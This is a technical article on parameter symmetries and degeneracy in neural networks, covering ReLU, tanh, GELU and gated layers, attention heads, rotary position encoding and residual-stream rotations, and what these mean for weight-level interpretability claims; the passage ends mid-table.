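# Parameter symmetries and degeneracy in explanations of neural network weights

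## Why many settings of the weights give the same network

A parameter symmetry of a neural network is a change to its weights that leaves its output the same on every possible input. Common architectures have a great many of these symmetries, so many different settings of the weights give the same function. A statement about particular weights may therefore be true of one network and false of another that behaves identically. Some sources call such a change a gauge symmetry, after the physics term for an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

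### Networks, weights and explanations

A neural network is a function of an input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text, and a long list of numbers called weights. The architecture determines the formula, and training sets the weights. In the simplest architecture, neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its incoming weights, adds up the products and usually a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The next layer multiplies the result by the neuron's outgoing weights.

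Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs on the training data are from the desired ones. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) write the loss as a measure of error applied to the network's outputs, so it depends on the weights only through those outputs. Unless training adds a penalty on the weights themselves, the loss does not favour one list of weights over another that gives the same outputs.

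A weight-level explanation is an account of what a network computes that refers to its weights and can be checked against them. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), likens the search for one to reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights correspond to the program's binary code, and the activations, the numbers that neurons output, correspond to its memory. The volume of the input space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can explore it by testing, but the weights are a finite description of what the network does on every possible input.

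In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, on Python code while keeping almost all weights at zero. In one of these models they found the complete circuit that closes a quoted string with the right kind of quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and each edge is a single nonzero weight. Another circuit decides whether a list should end in one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so the result shrinks as the text gets longer. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and the full network did. Tests on short lists alone would not have revealed this failure.

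There are also engineering reasons to explain a model in terms of the objects that do the computing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that such an explanation should let us edit the model predictably and foresee how it will perform on data unlike those already studied. As a proof of concept, they edited by hand the part of a small language model that predicts emotions. They also note that such explanations are hard to find because the weights form one long vector with no obvious division into parts.

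Single weights are poor candidates for the parts of an explanation, at least in ordinary networks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short description of when a given weight matters, then tested the description on fresh text. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Even when a weight passes, its size or its position in the list of weights may still be due to a symmetry.

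### Two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two ReLU neurons, no biases and one output. Neuron 1 has incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 2. Neuron 2 has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 5. The output is

f(x₁, x₂) = 2 · ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) + 5 · ReLU(x₁).

At the input (1, 1), neuron 1 contributes 2 × 7 = 14 and neuron 2 contributes 5 × 1 = 5, for a total of 19. Neuron 2 contributes less even though its outgoing weight is larger (5 against 2), so an analyst could misread the larger weight as a sign that neuron 2 matters more.

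Swapping the two neurons in the list, each with its incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged because the order of terms in a sum does not matter. But if "neuron 2" means the second neuron in the list, the swap makes the analyst's sentence false. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, state the general rule that reordering a hidden layer requires relabeling the outputs of the weight matrix before it and the inputs of the matrix after it in the same way. Swapping only the incoming weights would give a different network, with output 37 at (1, 1).

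The analyst can repair the sentence by letting the name follow the neuron, so that neuron 2 is the one that responds to x₁ alone, wherever it stands. Then multiply neuron 1's incoming weights by 1/10 and its outgoing weight by 10. Since ReLU(z/10) = ReLU(z)/10, the two factors cancel on every input. The repaired sentence is now false as well, 5 against 20. (The original sentence, which went by position, has meanwhile become true again.)

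| Setting | First in the list | Second in the list | Output at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4), outgoing 2 | (1, 0), outgoing 5 | 19 |
| After the swap | (1, 0), outgoing 5 | (3, 4), outgoing 2 | 19 |
| After the swap and the rescaling | (1, 0), outgoing 5 | (0.3, 0.4), outgoing 20 | 19 |

Barbiero and colleagues state this as a general principle, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) summarises. If two internal descriptions are transformations of each other and produce the same behaviour, then any difference between the explanations drawn from them comes from the interpreter's choice of representation. The same paper objects that the principle does not specify how violating it makes an existing method fail in a concrete way. The table shows such a failure, at least for claims about single weights, because a true claim becomes false while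 the network stays the same.

The number of equivalent settings grows quickly with layer size. A layer of 128 neurons has 128! possible orders, about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵ (Deng, Shen and Xiong, 2026, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*), and one can also choose each neuron's scale freely.

### Equivalence class, invariant, canonical form

The equivalence class of a weight setting is the set of all settings that the symmetries can turn it into. In the example, the class contains every network in which one neuron has incoming weights (3a, 4a) and outgoing weight 2/a, and the other has incoming weights (b, 0) and outgoing weight 5/b, for any positive a and b and with the neurons in either order. The network has six weights, but two of its six degrees of freedom, the scales a and b, have no effect on what it computes.

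An invariant is a quantity computed from the weights that has the same value throughout an equivalence class. One example is the length of a neuron's incoming weight vector times its outgoing weight, provided each neuron keeps its label when the neurons are reordered. For neuron 1, this product is 5 × 2 = 10 before the rescaling and 0.5 × 20 = 10 after it; for neuron 2, it is 1 × 5 = 5. In this network, the product is also the most that the neuron can add to the output for an input of length 1. If the analyst meant to identify which neuron can have the greater influence, comparing the original outgoing weights, 2 and 5, gave the wrong answer.

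*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) uses this product to build a complete test of equivalence for networks with one hidden layer. A ReLU neuron switches on and off along a line in the input space (a plane or hyperplane when there are more than two inputs). For each line, the test adds up the products of all neurons that share it. Two networks are equivalent under the symmetries the paper considers exactly when these sums and a leftover linear part agree. The linear part is necessary because the sums don't show which side of the line a neuron is active on. For example, a neuron with incoming weights (−3, −4) and outgoing weight 2 has the same line as neuron 1 and the same product, 10, but it is active on the opposite side. Replacing neuron 1 with it changes the linear part from (11x₁ + 8x₂)/2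 to (−x₁ − 8x₂)/2, so the two networks are not equivalent.

A canonical form is the one representative that a fixed rule picks from each equivalence class, so two analysts who follow the same rule will write down the same numbers for equivalent networks. One possible rule rescales every neuron until its incoming weight vector has length 1, then lists the neurons by outgoing weight, largest first. Under this rule, all three rows of the table reduce to (0.6, 0.8) with outgoing weight 10, followed by (1, 0) with outgoing weight 5.

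The rule is still a convention. If it instead set every outgoing weight to 1, the same network would have incoming weights (6, 8) and (5, 0), and it would be false to say that its outgoing weights differ. Rescaling a network this way after training does not change its performance. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) describes a penalty that steers the weights towards a chosen representative of the equivalent settings during training. In a small regression experiment, a weak penalty left performance essentially unchanged, while a strong one could increase validation error.

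### Three kinds of freedom

Symmetries are one kind of degeneracy, which is any freedom to change the weights without changing, or without noticeably changing, the network's behaviour. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider degeneracy a central problem for current methods of reverse engineering, because it makes the computation harder to see in the weights. Degeneracy has three sources, and an analyst has to deal with each differently.

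Swapping and rescaling leave the network's output unchanged whatever its weights are. Zhao and colleagues define the strictest sort of symmetry as a group of transformations that all preserve the output for every weight setting and every input. Such symmetries follow from the architecture's formula, so one can list them without looking at trained weights. For ReLU networks, Deng and colleagues prove that swaps and positive rescalings are the only suitably smooth ones.

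Other changes preserve the output only for particular weights. Suppose that neuron 2 also had incoming weights (3, 4). The output would be (2 + 5) · ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), so only the sum of the outgoing weights would matter, and outgoing weights of 3 and 4 would give the same output as 2 and 5. With neuron 2's actual incoming weights, the same change raises the output at (1, 1) from 19 to 25. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the output. Theiss and colleagues count duplicated neurons, and groups of neurons that cancel one another, among the symmetries, so they don't limit the word to changes that preserve the output at every weight setting.

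Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, call the set of all weight settings that give the same function a fiber. The fiber always contains the equivalence class generated by swaps and rescalings, and a coincidence in the weights, such as a dead or duplicated neuron, makes it larger. In deeper networks it can be larger even without dead or duplicated neurons, because a later layer may hide the place where an earlier neuron switches on. The amount of extra freedom varies between weight settings. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that, for architectures in which no layer is narrower than the input, a set of weight settings with positive volume has no freedom beyond swaps and rescalings. The architecture alone therefore does not determine how much extra freedom a network has, and the analyst has to examine its weights.

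The remaining changes alter the function, but only on inputs that the data do not contain. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are never negative in the dataset, as with the brightness of pixels. Neither neuron then has a negative sum to cut off, so the output is 11x₁ + 8x₂. Changing the incoming weights to (0.5, 4) for neuron 1 and (2, 0) for neuron 2, while keeping the outgoing weights at 2 and 5, gives the same output on every input in the dataset. At (−1, 1), however, the original network gives 2 and the altered one gives 7.

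This is a harder problem than the swap or the rescaling because the invariant no longer helps. The products have changed from 10 and 5 to about 8.1 and 10, which reverses the ranking of the two neurons. Someone who sees only the outputs on this dataset cannot tell which ranking is right.

To measure such changes, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues define the behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the changed network's outputs and the original's on a dataset. This loss is zero here. They prefer it to the ordinary loss because two quite different functions can have the same average error.

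Changes to the weights that preserve the predictions on the training set can still alter the function the network computes, so they are not mere redundancies. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, distinguishes them from changes that preserve the whole function and shows that the difference matters for grokking, in which a network's performance on new data improves long after it has fitted the training data. For models that are linear in their weights, Kim derives a slow late phase of this kind. During this phase, weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, moves the model along directions that leave every training prediction fixed but change the predictions elsewhere.

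### An order of work

These distinctions suggest that an analyst should first list the exact symmetries of the architecture, because this requires neither data nor trained weights. The analyst can then restate each claim about the weights, either in terms of invariants or in a canonical form whose rule is given with the claim. Comparing two networks comes last, because until their neurons and scales are matched, a difference between their weights may only reflect how the neurons are numbered or scaled.

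The next step is to search for free directions in weight space, along which the outputs on a dataset do not change. These include continuous symmetries such as rescaling, so one needs the list of known symmetries to tell which directions are new. The last step is to judge whether the account is unique, or whether a different one, and not just the same account in other coordinates, would fit the weights and the behaviour equally well.

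## Listing the exact symmetries of a feedforward network

The exact symmetries of a feedforward network follow from its activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its summed input. It is harder to determine whether the resulting list is complete, which depends on the network's depth and weights.

### Reading the list off the activation function

Write a hidden layer and the layer after it as

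f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

The rows of W₁ are the neurons' incoming weights, b₁ holds their biases, the columns of W₂ are their outgoing weights, and σ applies the activation function to each neuron's sum. Suppose that two invertible matrices A and B satisfy σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector of sums z. Then replacing W₁ by AW₁, b₁ by Ab₁ and W₂ by W₂B⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged:

W₂B⁻¹ σ(AW₁x + Ab₁) + b₂ = W₂B⁻¹B σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = f(x).

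Zhao and colleagues use this rule to collect the known symmetries of common network components. In a deeper network, the rule applies to each pair of adjacent layers.

The simplest choice for A is a permutation matrix P, which reorders the neurons. The layer applies the same σ to each neuron separately, so σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). This holds for any activation function σ, so a layer of n neurons has n! equivalent orderings. Hecht-Nielsen described this symmetry in 1990. He also proved that weight space contains a "minimal search set", in which no two settings are reorderings of each other.

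For ReLU, A can also be a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. If a > 0, then

ReLU(az) = max(0, az) = a · max(0, z) = a · ReLU(z),

so each of the n neurons has its own continuous scale. The bias has to change along with the incoming weights, or the neuron would switch on at a different place. A negative a does not work, because ReLU(−z) is zero wherever ReLU(z) is positive. Other powers change the exchange rate: with a squared ReLU, multiplying the incoming weights by a means dividing the outgoing weights by a².

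The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of n neurons therefore has 2ⁿ equivalent sign patterns. Unlike ReLU, tanh does not allow rescaling. If tanh(az) = b · tanh(z) held for every z and some positive a, then letting z grow would give b = 1, and comparing the slopes at zero would give a = b, so a = 1. Counting both sign patterns and orderings of the neurons, a tanh layer of three neurons has 2³ × 3! = 48 equivalent settings, while a ReLU layer of the same size has infinitely many.

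GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, is z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It lacks ReLU's exact rescaling symmetry because Φ(z) depends on the absolute size of the sum z. If azΦ(az) = bzΦ(z) for all z, then b must equal a, because both values of Φ are close to ½ near z = 0. That leaves Φ(az) = Φ(z), so a = 1. For example, GELU(1) is 0.841, but doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one gives GELU(2)/2 = 0.977. For large positive sums, Φ is almost 1, so the rescaling is approximately a symmetry.

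Many recent language models use gated layers, in which each hidden unit multiplies φ(g · x) by u · x, where φ is an activation function. The linear factor u · x restores a rescaling symmetry for any φ. Multiplying u by any nonzero c and dividing the unit's outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. Since c can be negative, both the sign and the length of u are arbitrary. The gate weights g cannot be changed in a similar way unless φ itself has a symmetry.

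| Activation | Identity behind the symmetry | Freedom of n neurons besides the n! orderings |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU(az) = a · ReLU(z) for a > 0 | n positive scales |
| tanh | tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) | 2ⁿ sign patterns |
| GELU | none of this form | none of this form |
| Gated layer | (cu) · x = c(u · x) for c ≠ 0 | n nonzero scales |
| No activation | every invertible matrix passes through | all invertible n × n matrices |

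The last row matters mostly for attention, where some pairs of matrices have no activation between them.

In a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position of an image, Deng and colleagues count one scale per channel, not one per position. They also calculate that the scales make up about a third of the parameter count in a network with one hidden layer and a single input. In a deep network where every layer has width W, the share is about 1/(W + 1), or one parameter in a thousand at width 1,000. The scales are therefore a small part of the total freedom in a wide network, even though each affects every weight going into and out of its neuron.

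### When the list is complete

So far the argument shows only that these changes preserve the function. The analyst also needs to know that the list is complete before concluding that two networks compute different functions because no listed change connects them.

In 1992, Sussmann identified all the exact symmetries of minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer, where minimal means that no smaller network computes the same function. If two such networks compute the same function, one can be turned into the other by reordering hidden neurons and flipping their signs. A minimal network has no neuron with zero outgoing weights, no neuron with zero incoming weights (its output is constant, so a bias can replace it), and no two neurons that agree up to sign. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) cites a later extension to tanh networks of any architecture,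 where tanh(t) = −tanh(−t) is again the only source of redundancy besides reordering. It adds that no list of single-layer changes can be complete for ReLU networks, because some of their symmetries span at least three layers.

Even one hidden ReLU layer needs some care. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

Reversing the signs of all three neurons' incoming weights, while leaving the outgoing weights alone, does not change the network's output. Because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z, the reversal subtracts x₁ + x₂ + (−x₁ − x₂), which is zero. At (1, 2), for example, the original gives 1 + 2 + 0 and the reversed network gives 0 + 0 + 3. No reordering or positive rescaling turns one network into the other, although every neuron contributes and the three switch on along different lines. Zhao and colleagues summarise an earlier theorem as requiring only that no two neurons share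 such a line, but this example shows that the condition is too weak to rule out other symmetries. The same reversal works for GELU, since GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z.

But the reversal depends on an exact cancellation, which almost any small change to the weights destroys. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) classifies all such cases for one hidden layer. Generic weights, which have no exact coincidences of this sort, have only the reordering and rescaling symmetries. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution are generic with probability 1.

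The proofs for deeper ReLU networks use geometry. Such a network is linear on each of many regions of the input space, and its slope changes where a neuron switches on or off. A first-layer neuron switches along a flat boundary. A later neuron's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's, so the bends show which neuron comes first. Rolnick and Kording (2020) used this to build a procedure that recovers the weights from the function, up to the order and scale of the neurons. The procedure requires that the boundaries of every two neurons in adjacent layers cross, that boundaries meet without coincidences, and that regions with different on/off patterns never join into one linear piece. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) point out in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that the procedure guarantees uniqueness only among networks that meet the same conditions, and that it does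 not determine on which side of its boundary each neuron in the last hidden layer is active. The three-neuron example shows that this ambiguity can be real.

Phuong and Lampert (2020) considered networks whose layers never widen from input to output and whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two. They proved that each such architecture has an open set of weight settings (one that contains, with each setting, all sufficiently small changes to it) for which no other generic setting gives the same function, apart from reorderings and rescalings. Grillo and Montúfar drop the condition on widening and the restriction to generic alternatives, keeping only the minimum width of two. These theorems guarantee only that such a set exists, so a particular trained network may lie outside it.

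The completeness theorem of Deng and colleagues, mentioned earlier, instead concerns a single rule that maps every weight setting to another without ever changing the function. If every hidden layer has at least two neurons, the inputs include a small ball and the rule is quasianalytic, then the rule must be a fixed reordering combined with positive rescalings. Quasianalytic means, roughly, smooth enough that the rule's behaviour near one point determines it everywhere. This condition excludes patched rules such as "leave the weights alone unless neuron 7 is dead, and in that case change its incoming weights". This rule does nothing on an open set of weight settings, so if it were quasianalytic it would have to do nothing everywhere. The theorem therefore does not rule out other ways to change an analyst's particular weights without changing the function.

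### Where the list falls short

Coincidences in the weights, such as the zero outgoing weights and duplicated neurons described earlier, allow extra weight changes that don't affect the network's output. Random weights almost never have these properties exactly, and slightly perturbing the weights removes them.

A neuron that never fires is different, because it can remain inactive when its weights change slightly. In a network with one hidden layer and unrestricted inputs, every ReLU neuron with a nonzero incoming weight fires on some input. But neurons in a second hidden layer receive only the outputs of other ReLUs, which are never negative. If such a neuron's incoming weights and bias are all negative, it never fires, and neither those weights nor its outgoing weights affect the network's output. The neuron stays inactive under any sufficiently small change to the weights, so networks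 with this freedom occupy a positive share of weight space. The usual claim that the list of symmetries is exact for generic weights therefore holds for one hidden ReLU layer but not for two.

A neuron that is always on also allows parameters to change without changing the network's function. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ + 1), where h₁ and h₂ are first-layer ReLU outputs, and has outgoing weight 5. The sum is always positive, so the ReLU does nothing. Raising the bias from 1 to 4 adds 15 to the output, and lowering the output bias by 15 cancels it. Several always-on neurons in a layer behave like a layer without an activation function, so their incoming weights can be mixed linearly if the outgoing weights are adjusted to compensate. Gegenfurtner and colleagues calculate that r such neurons create r² continuous degrees of freedom beyond the rescalings, provided r is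 smaller than both the number of inputs to the layer and the number of outputs. Grillo and Montúfar prove that this can happen even in networks with no removable neuron, so Sussmann's link between minimality and uniqueness fails for deep ReLU networks.

A later layer can also hide where an earlier neuron switches on. Suppose the first layer computes u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(y), and the only second-layer neuron computes ReLU(2u − v − 6). That neuron outputs zero whenever x ≤ 3, so the output does not show that u starts to rise at x = 0. Replacing u with ReLU(x − 1) and the second-layer bias with −4 leaves the function unchanged. An analyst who reported that the first neuron "detects positive x" would be describing one member of a continuous family of equivalent networks, in which that neuron can switch on at any value of x up to and including 3.

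For networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input, Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that these three mechanisms are the only ones at generic weights. Extra freedom exists exactly when some second-layer neuron's incoming weights and bias are all negative or all positive, or when every second-layer neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron and negative values everywhere else. These conditions depend only on signs, so we can also calculate how often random networks meet them. If each sign is an independent coin toss, a second-layer neuron with n₁ incoming weights and a bias has all its signs equal with probability 2^(−n₁). With five neurons in each hidden layer, about 15% of networks have extra freedom, compared with about 1% for ten in each and about 96% for five in the first and a hundred in the second.

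Deeper networks have no such simple test, and checking each pair of adjacent layers is not enough. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks with three hidden layers in which the first two layers together have only the standard symmetries, and so do the last two, but all three together have more.

*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*, where Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick named this extra freedom, describes other ways it can arise. Two neurons in adjacent layers may never be active on the same input. The weight between them then has no effect, because either the earlier neuron outputs zero or the later one is inactive. The activations at a hidden layer may also all lie in a flat subspace, in which case one can tilt a later neuron's boundary around that subspace without changing the network's output.

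To see how common such freedom is, the three researchers drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several architectures. At each setting they estimated the functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways small weight changes can alter the function. Their estimate was the rank of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, over a large sample of random inputs. Its maximum is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function. A lower value indicates continuous freedom beyond rescaling.

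| Width of input and hidden layers | Three hidden layers: share at the maximum | Five hidden layers: share at the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries became more common with depth, and less common when the input and hidden layers widened together. When the input stayed at five dimensions and only the hidden layers widened, the share of networks at the maximum fell slightly, so hidden width alone does not make these symmetries rarer. The measured rank can only underestimate the true dimension, because a sample may miss a small region where some weight matters, so the shares in the table are lower bounds. The researchers used 100 times as many inputs as the highest possible rank and found that their conclusions did not depend on the sample size.

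The experiment used small networks with random weights and did not follow them through training, which could raise or lower the figures. Training can also produce coincidences that are absent from random weights, and some methods are designed to do this. For example, almost all the weights in the weight-sparse transformers described earlier are exactly zero, so theorems about generic weights do not apply to them.

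An analyst can still use the standard list to reject claims, since a statement is not about the function if reordering or rescaling makes it false. To show that two networks differ, or that a weight must have its current value, the analyst also has to check the trained weights. In a network with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input, checking the signs of the second layer is enough if the weights are generic. In a deeper network, the analyst can look for neurons that are never or always active and compute the rank. If the rank reaches its maximum, rescaling is the only way to vary the weights continuously near their current values without changing the function, though a distant setting might still compute the same function.

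## Listing the exact symmetries of a transformer

A transformer's feedforward layers have the same symmetries as those in any other network. Attention layers add more symmetries because they multiply pairs of weight matrices with no activation function in between. The residual stream, the vector that all the layers read from and write to, introduces others because the choice of its coordinate axes is largely a convention.

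### What an attention head computes

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one residual-stream vector for each token. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its output to them. A feedforward layer processes each token separately, while an attention layer moves information between tokens through several parallel heads.

Let d be the width of the residual stream, d_h the size of a head, and X the matrix whose rows are the token vectors, so that weight matrices multiply from the right. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K, each d × d_h, turn every token's vector into a query and a key. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, divided by √d_h, is a score. The softmax function converts each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The value matrix W_V, also d × d_h, turns every token's vector into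 a value, and the head averages the values using those weights. The output matrix W_O, of size d_h × d, expands the average to the width of the stream. Altogether,

head(X) = softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d_h) X W_V W_O,

and the layer adds up the results of its heads.

### Two arbitrary matrices per head

The query and key matrices enter this formula only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, and the value and output matrices only through W_V W_O. Take any two invertible d_h × d_h matrices M and N. Replacing W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ gives

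(W_Q M)(M⁻¹W_Kᵀ) = W_Q W_Kᵀ,

and replacing W_V by W_V N and W_O by N⁻¹W_O leaves W_V W_O unchanged in the same way. Reordering the heads changes nothing either, because the layer only adds them up.

In a head of size 2, for example, a query (q₁, q₂) and a key (k₁, k₂) have the score q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ before the division. If we change every query to (q₁, q₁ + q₂) and every key to (k₁ − k₂, k₂), the score becomes q₁(k₁ − k₂) + (q₁ + q₂)k₂, which equals the original. But if the second query coordinate used to respond only to verbs, it now also responds to whatever the first one detects. A claim about a single query coordinate therefore depends on the choice of M.

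This freedom is large, but both matrices are still necessary. With a width of 768 and heads of size 128, a head's query and key matrices hold 196,608 numbers, and M accounts for 16,384 of them. *Your Query Is My Key* (SS, 2026) examines using a single matrix for both queries and keys. Token A's score for token B must then equal B's score for A, and no token can give itself a negative score. Most heads do not satisfy these constraints, so no choice of M can make their query and key matrices equal.

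### When the attention list is complete

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that an attention layer has no other symmetries under three mild conditions: the head size must not exceed the width of the stream, both products must have the highest rank that the head size allows, and no two heads in a layer may have the same query-key product. If two such layers give the same output for every sequence of every length, some reordering of the heads, together with one M and one N per head, turns one layer into the other. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* for layers that may differ in their number of heads, and conclude that layers with the same outputs must have the same number.

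The proof uses an independence lemma, which states that if heads with different query-key products add up to zero on every input, then each head's value-output product is zero. If two layers compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a larger layer that always outputs zero. A head whose query-key product had no counterpart in the other layer would then need a value-output product of zero, which the rank condition forbids. So each head pairs with a head in the other layer that has the same query-key and value-output products. Finally, by a standard result in linear algebra, two full-rank factorisations of the same matrix differ only by an invertible matrix between the factors.

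The conditions on rank and on distinct query-key products exclude coincidences like those in feedforward networks. If two heads have the same query-key product, they compute the same attention weights, so the layer's output depends only on the sum of their value-output products, just as it depends only on the summed outgoing weights of duplicated neurons in a feedforward network. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, use the same fact to split one head into two, dividing its value-output product between them in any proportion. If a head's output matrix has a row of zeros, the matching column of its value matrix can take any values. Random weights satisfy the conditions with probability 1. For a trained model, an analyst can check them by computing the ranks and comparing the products.

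The theorem's formula has no causal mask, which stops a token in a language model from attending to later ones. The conclusion still holds with a mask, because the last token attends to the whole sequence and, without position encoding, any token can be placed last.

Omitting biases is more serious, because they create freedom that the theorem doesn't list. A bias vector added to every key shifts all of a given query's scores by the same amount. Adding a constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output, so the key bias can take any value without affecting the layer's output. A bias added to every value vector passes through the weighted average unchanged, because the attention weights sum to 1, so a bias at the layer's output can replace it.

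Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, independently derived the same symmetry group, again for generic weights. They also tested it on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations in the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, while transformations outside it produced large errors. The experiment confirms that the transformations in the group are symmetries, but only the proof can show that there are no others.

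### What rotary position encoding removes

The scores defined so far do not depend on word order. One remedy is to add a fixed vector for each position to the token vectors before the first layer. Tran, Bui and colleagues show that this does not change the symmetries of attention, because it only shifts the inputs.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which the LLaMA and Qwen models use, does change them. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into d_h/2 pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair has its own frequency, meaning the angle it turns per position. The score between a query at position m and a key at position n becomes

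x_m W_Q R W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ / √d_h,

where R is the rotation for the offset m − n. Since R stands between the two weight matrices, M and M⁻¹ no longer meet. They cancel for all token vectors only if M R M⁻¹ = R, so M has to commute with the rotation for every offset.

Doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving the first coordinate of every key is a symmetry without RoPE, but not with it. Suppose a head has one coordinate pair, the query is (1, 0), the key is (0, 1), and θ is the angle for their offset. With RoPE, the score before the division is −sin θ. The rescaling changes it to −2 sin θ, which equals the original only where sin θ is zero.

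To find the matrices that do commute, treat each coordinate pair as a complex number z, so that a rotation by θ is multiplication by e^(iθ). Cut M into 2 × 2 blocks, each of which maps one pair to another or to itself. Every such block has the form z ↦ αz + βz̄, where z̄ is the complex conjugate. If the pairs turn by θ and φ, commuting requires

e^(iφ)(αz + βz̄) = αe^(iθ)z + βe^(−iθ)z̄ for every z.

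So α must be zero unless φ = θ, and β must be zero unless φ = −θ (up to full turns). RoPE gives every pair a different frequency, and no frequency is the negative of another, so blocks between different pairs are zero. Within a pair, only α can be nonzero, so the block multiplies the pair by a complex number, which rotates and scales it. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly prove in *GaugeRoPE* that an exact linear compression of keys cannot mix coordinates that rotate at different frequencies.

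Rotary position embeddings reduce each head's query-key freedom to one scaled rotation per frequency pair. For a head of size 128, that freedom drops from 16,384 dimensions to 128, two for each of the 64 pairs. The value-output freedom stays the same because the embeddings do not rotate the values. Tran, Bui and colleagues prove that this shorter list of symmetries is complete if all four matrices have full rank, the rotated query-key products are nonzero, and the products of any two heads differ for at least one offset. Wang and Wang find the same group.

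RoPE makes part of the query-key coordinate system meaningful. An analyst can say that a head relies on its slowly rotating pairs, because no symmetry moves weight from one frequency to another. The two coordinates within a pair remain interchangeable. A key bias also now affects attention, because its contribution to the score depends on the distance between the tokens.

In many models, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. The heads in such a group must also share M and N, which reduces the freedom further.

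### One rotation for the whole residual stream

If a transformer had no normalisation, one could multiply everything the layers write to the residual stream by an invertible d × d matrix S, and apply S⁻¹ wherever a layer reads from it, without changing any layer's input. Real transformers normalise the stream before each layer, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) points out that normalisation commutes with an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) but not with a general S.

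RMSNorm, the usual normalisation in recent language models, divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation Q does not change the length of a vector. Without the gains, therefore,

RMSNorm(xQ) = RMSNorm(x)Q.

The gains break this symmetry because rotating before applying them generally gives a different result from rotating after. Take a stream of width 2 and, for simplicity, normalise by length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Gains of 2 and 1 turn this into (1.2, 0.8), and a quarter turn then gives (−0.8, 1.2). If the quarter turn comes first, (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3), which normalises to (−0.8, 0.6), and the gains then give (−1.6, 0.6).

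But the gains can be folded into the next weight matrices. Each gain multiplies one coordinate that those matrices read, so multiplying the corresponding rows by the gain and setting the gain to 1 leaves the function unchanged. After this folding, RMSNorm commutes with every rotation. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) notes that if unequal gains are left in place, only the rotations that preserve the gains are exact symmetries. The equivalence class is still just as large, because folding is itself a symmetry and can always be done first.

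Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, state the full rule for a transformer with folded gains. For any orthogonal Q, make these replacements:

| Part of the model | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Embedding, which turns tokens into vectors | W_E → W_E Q |
| Matrices that read from the stream (queries, keys, values, first feedforward matrix) | W → QᵀW |
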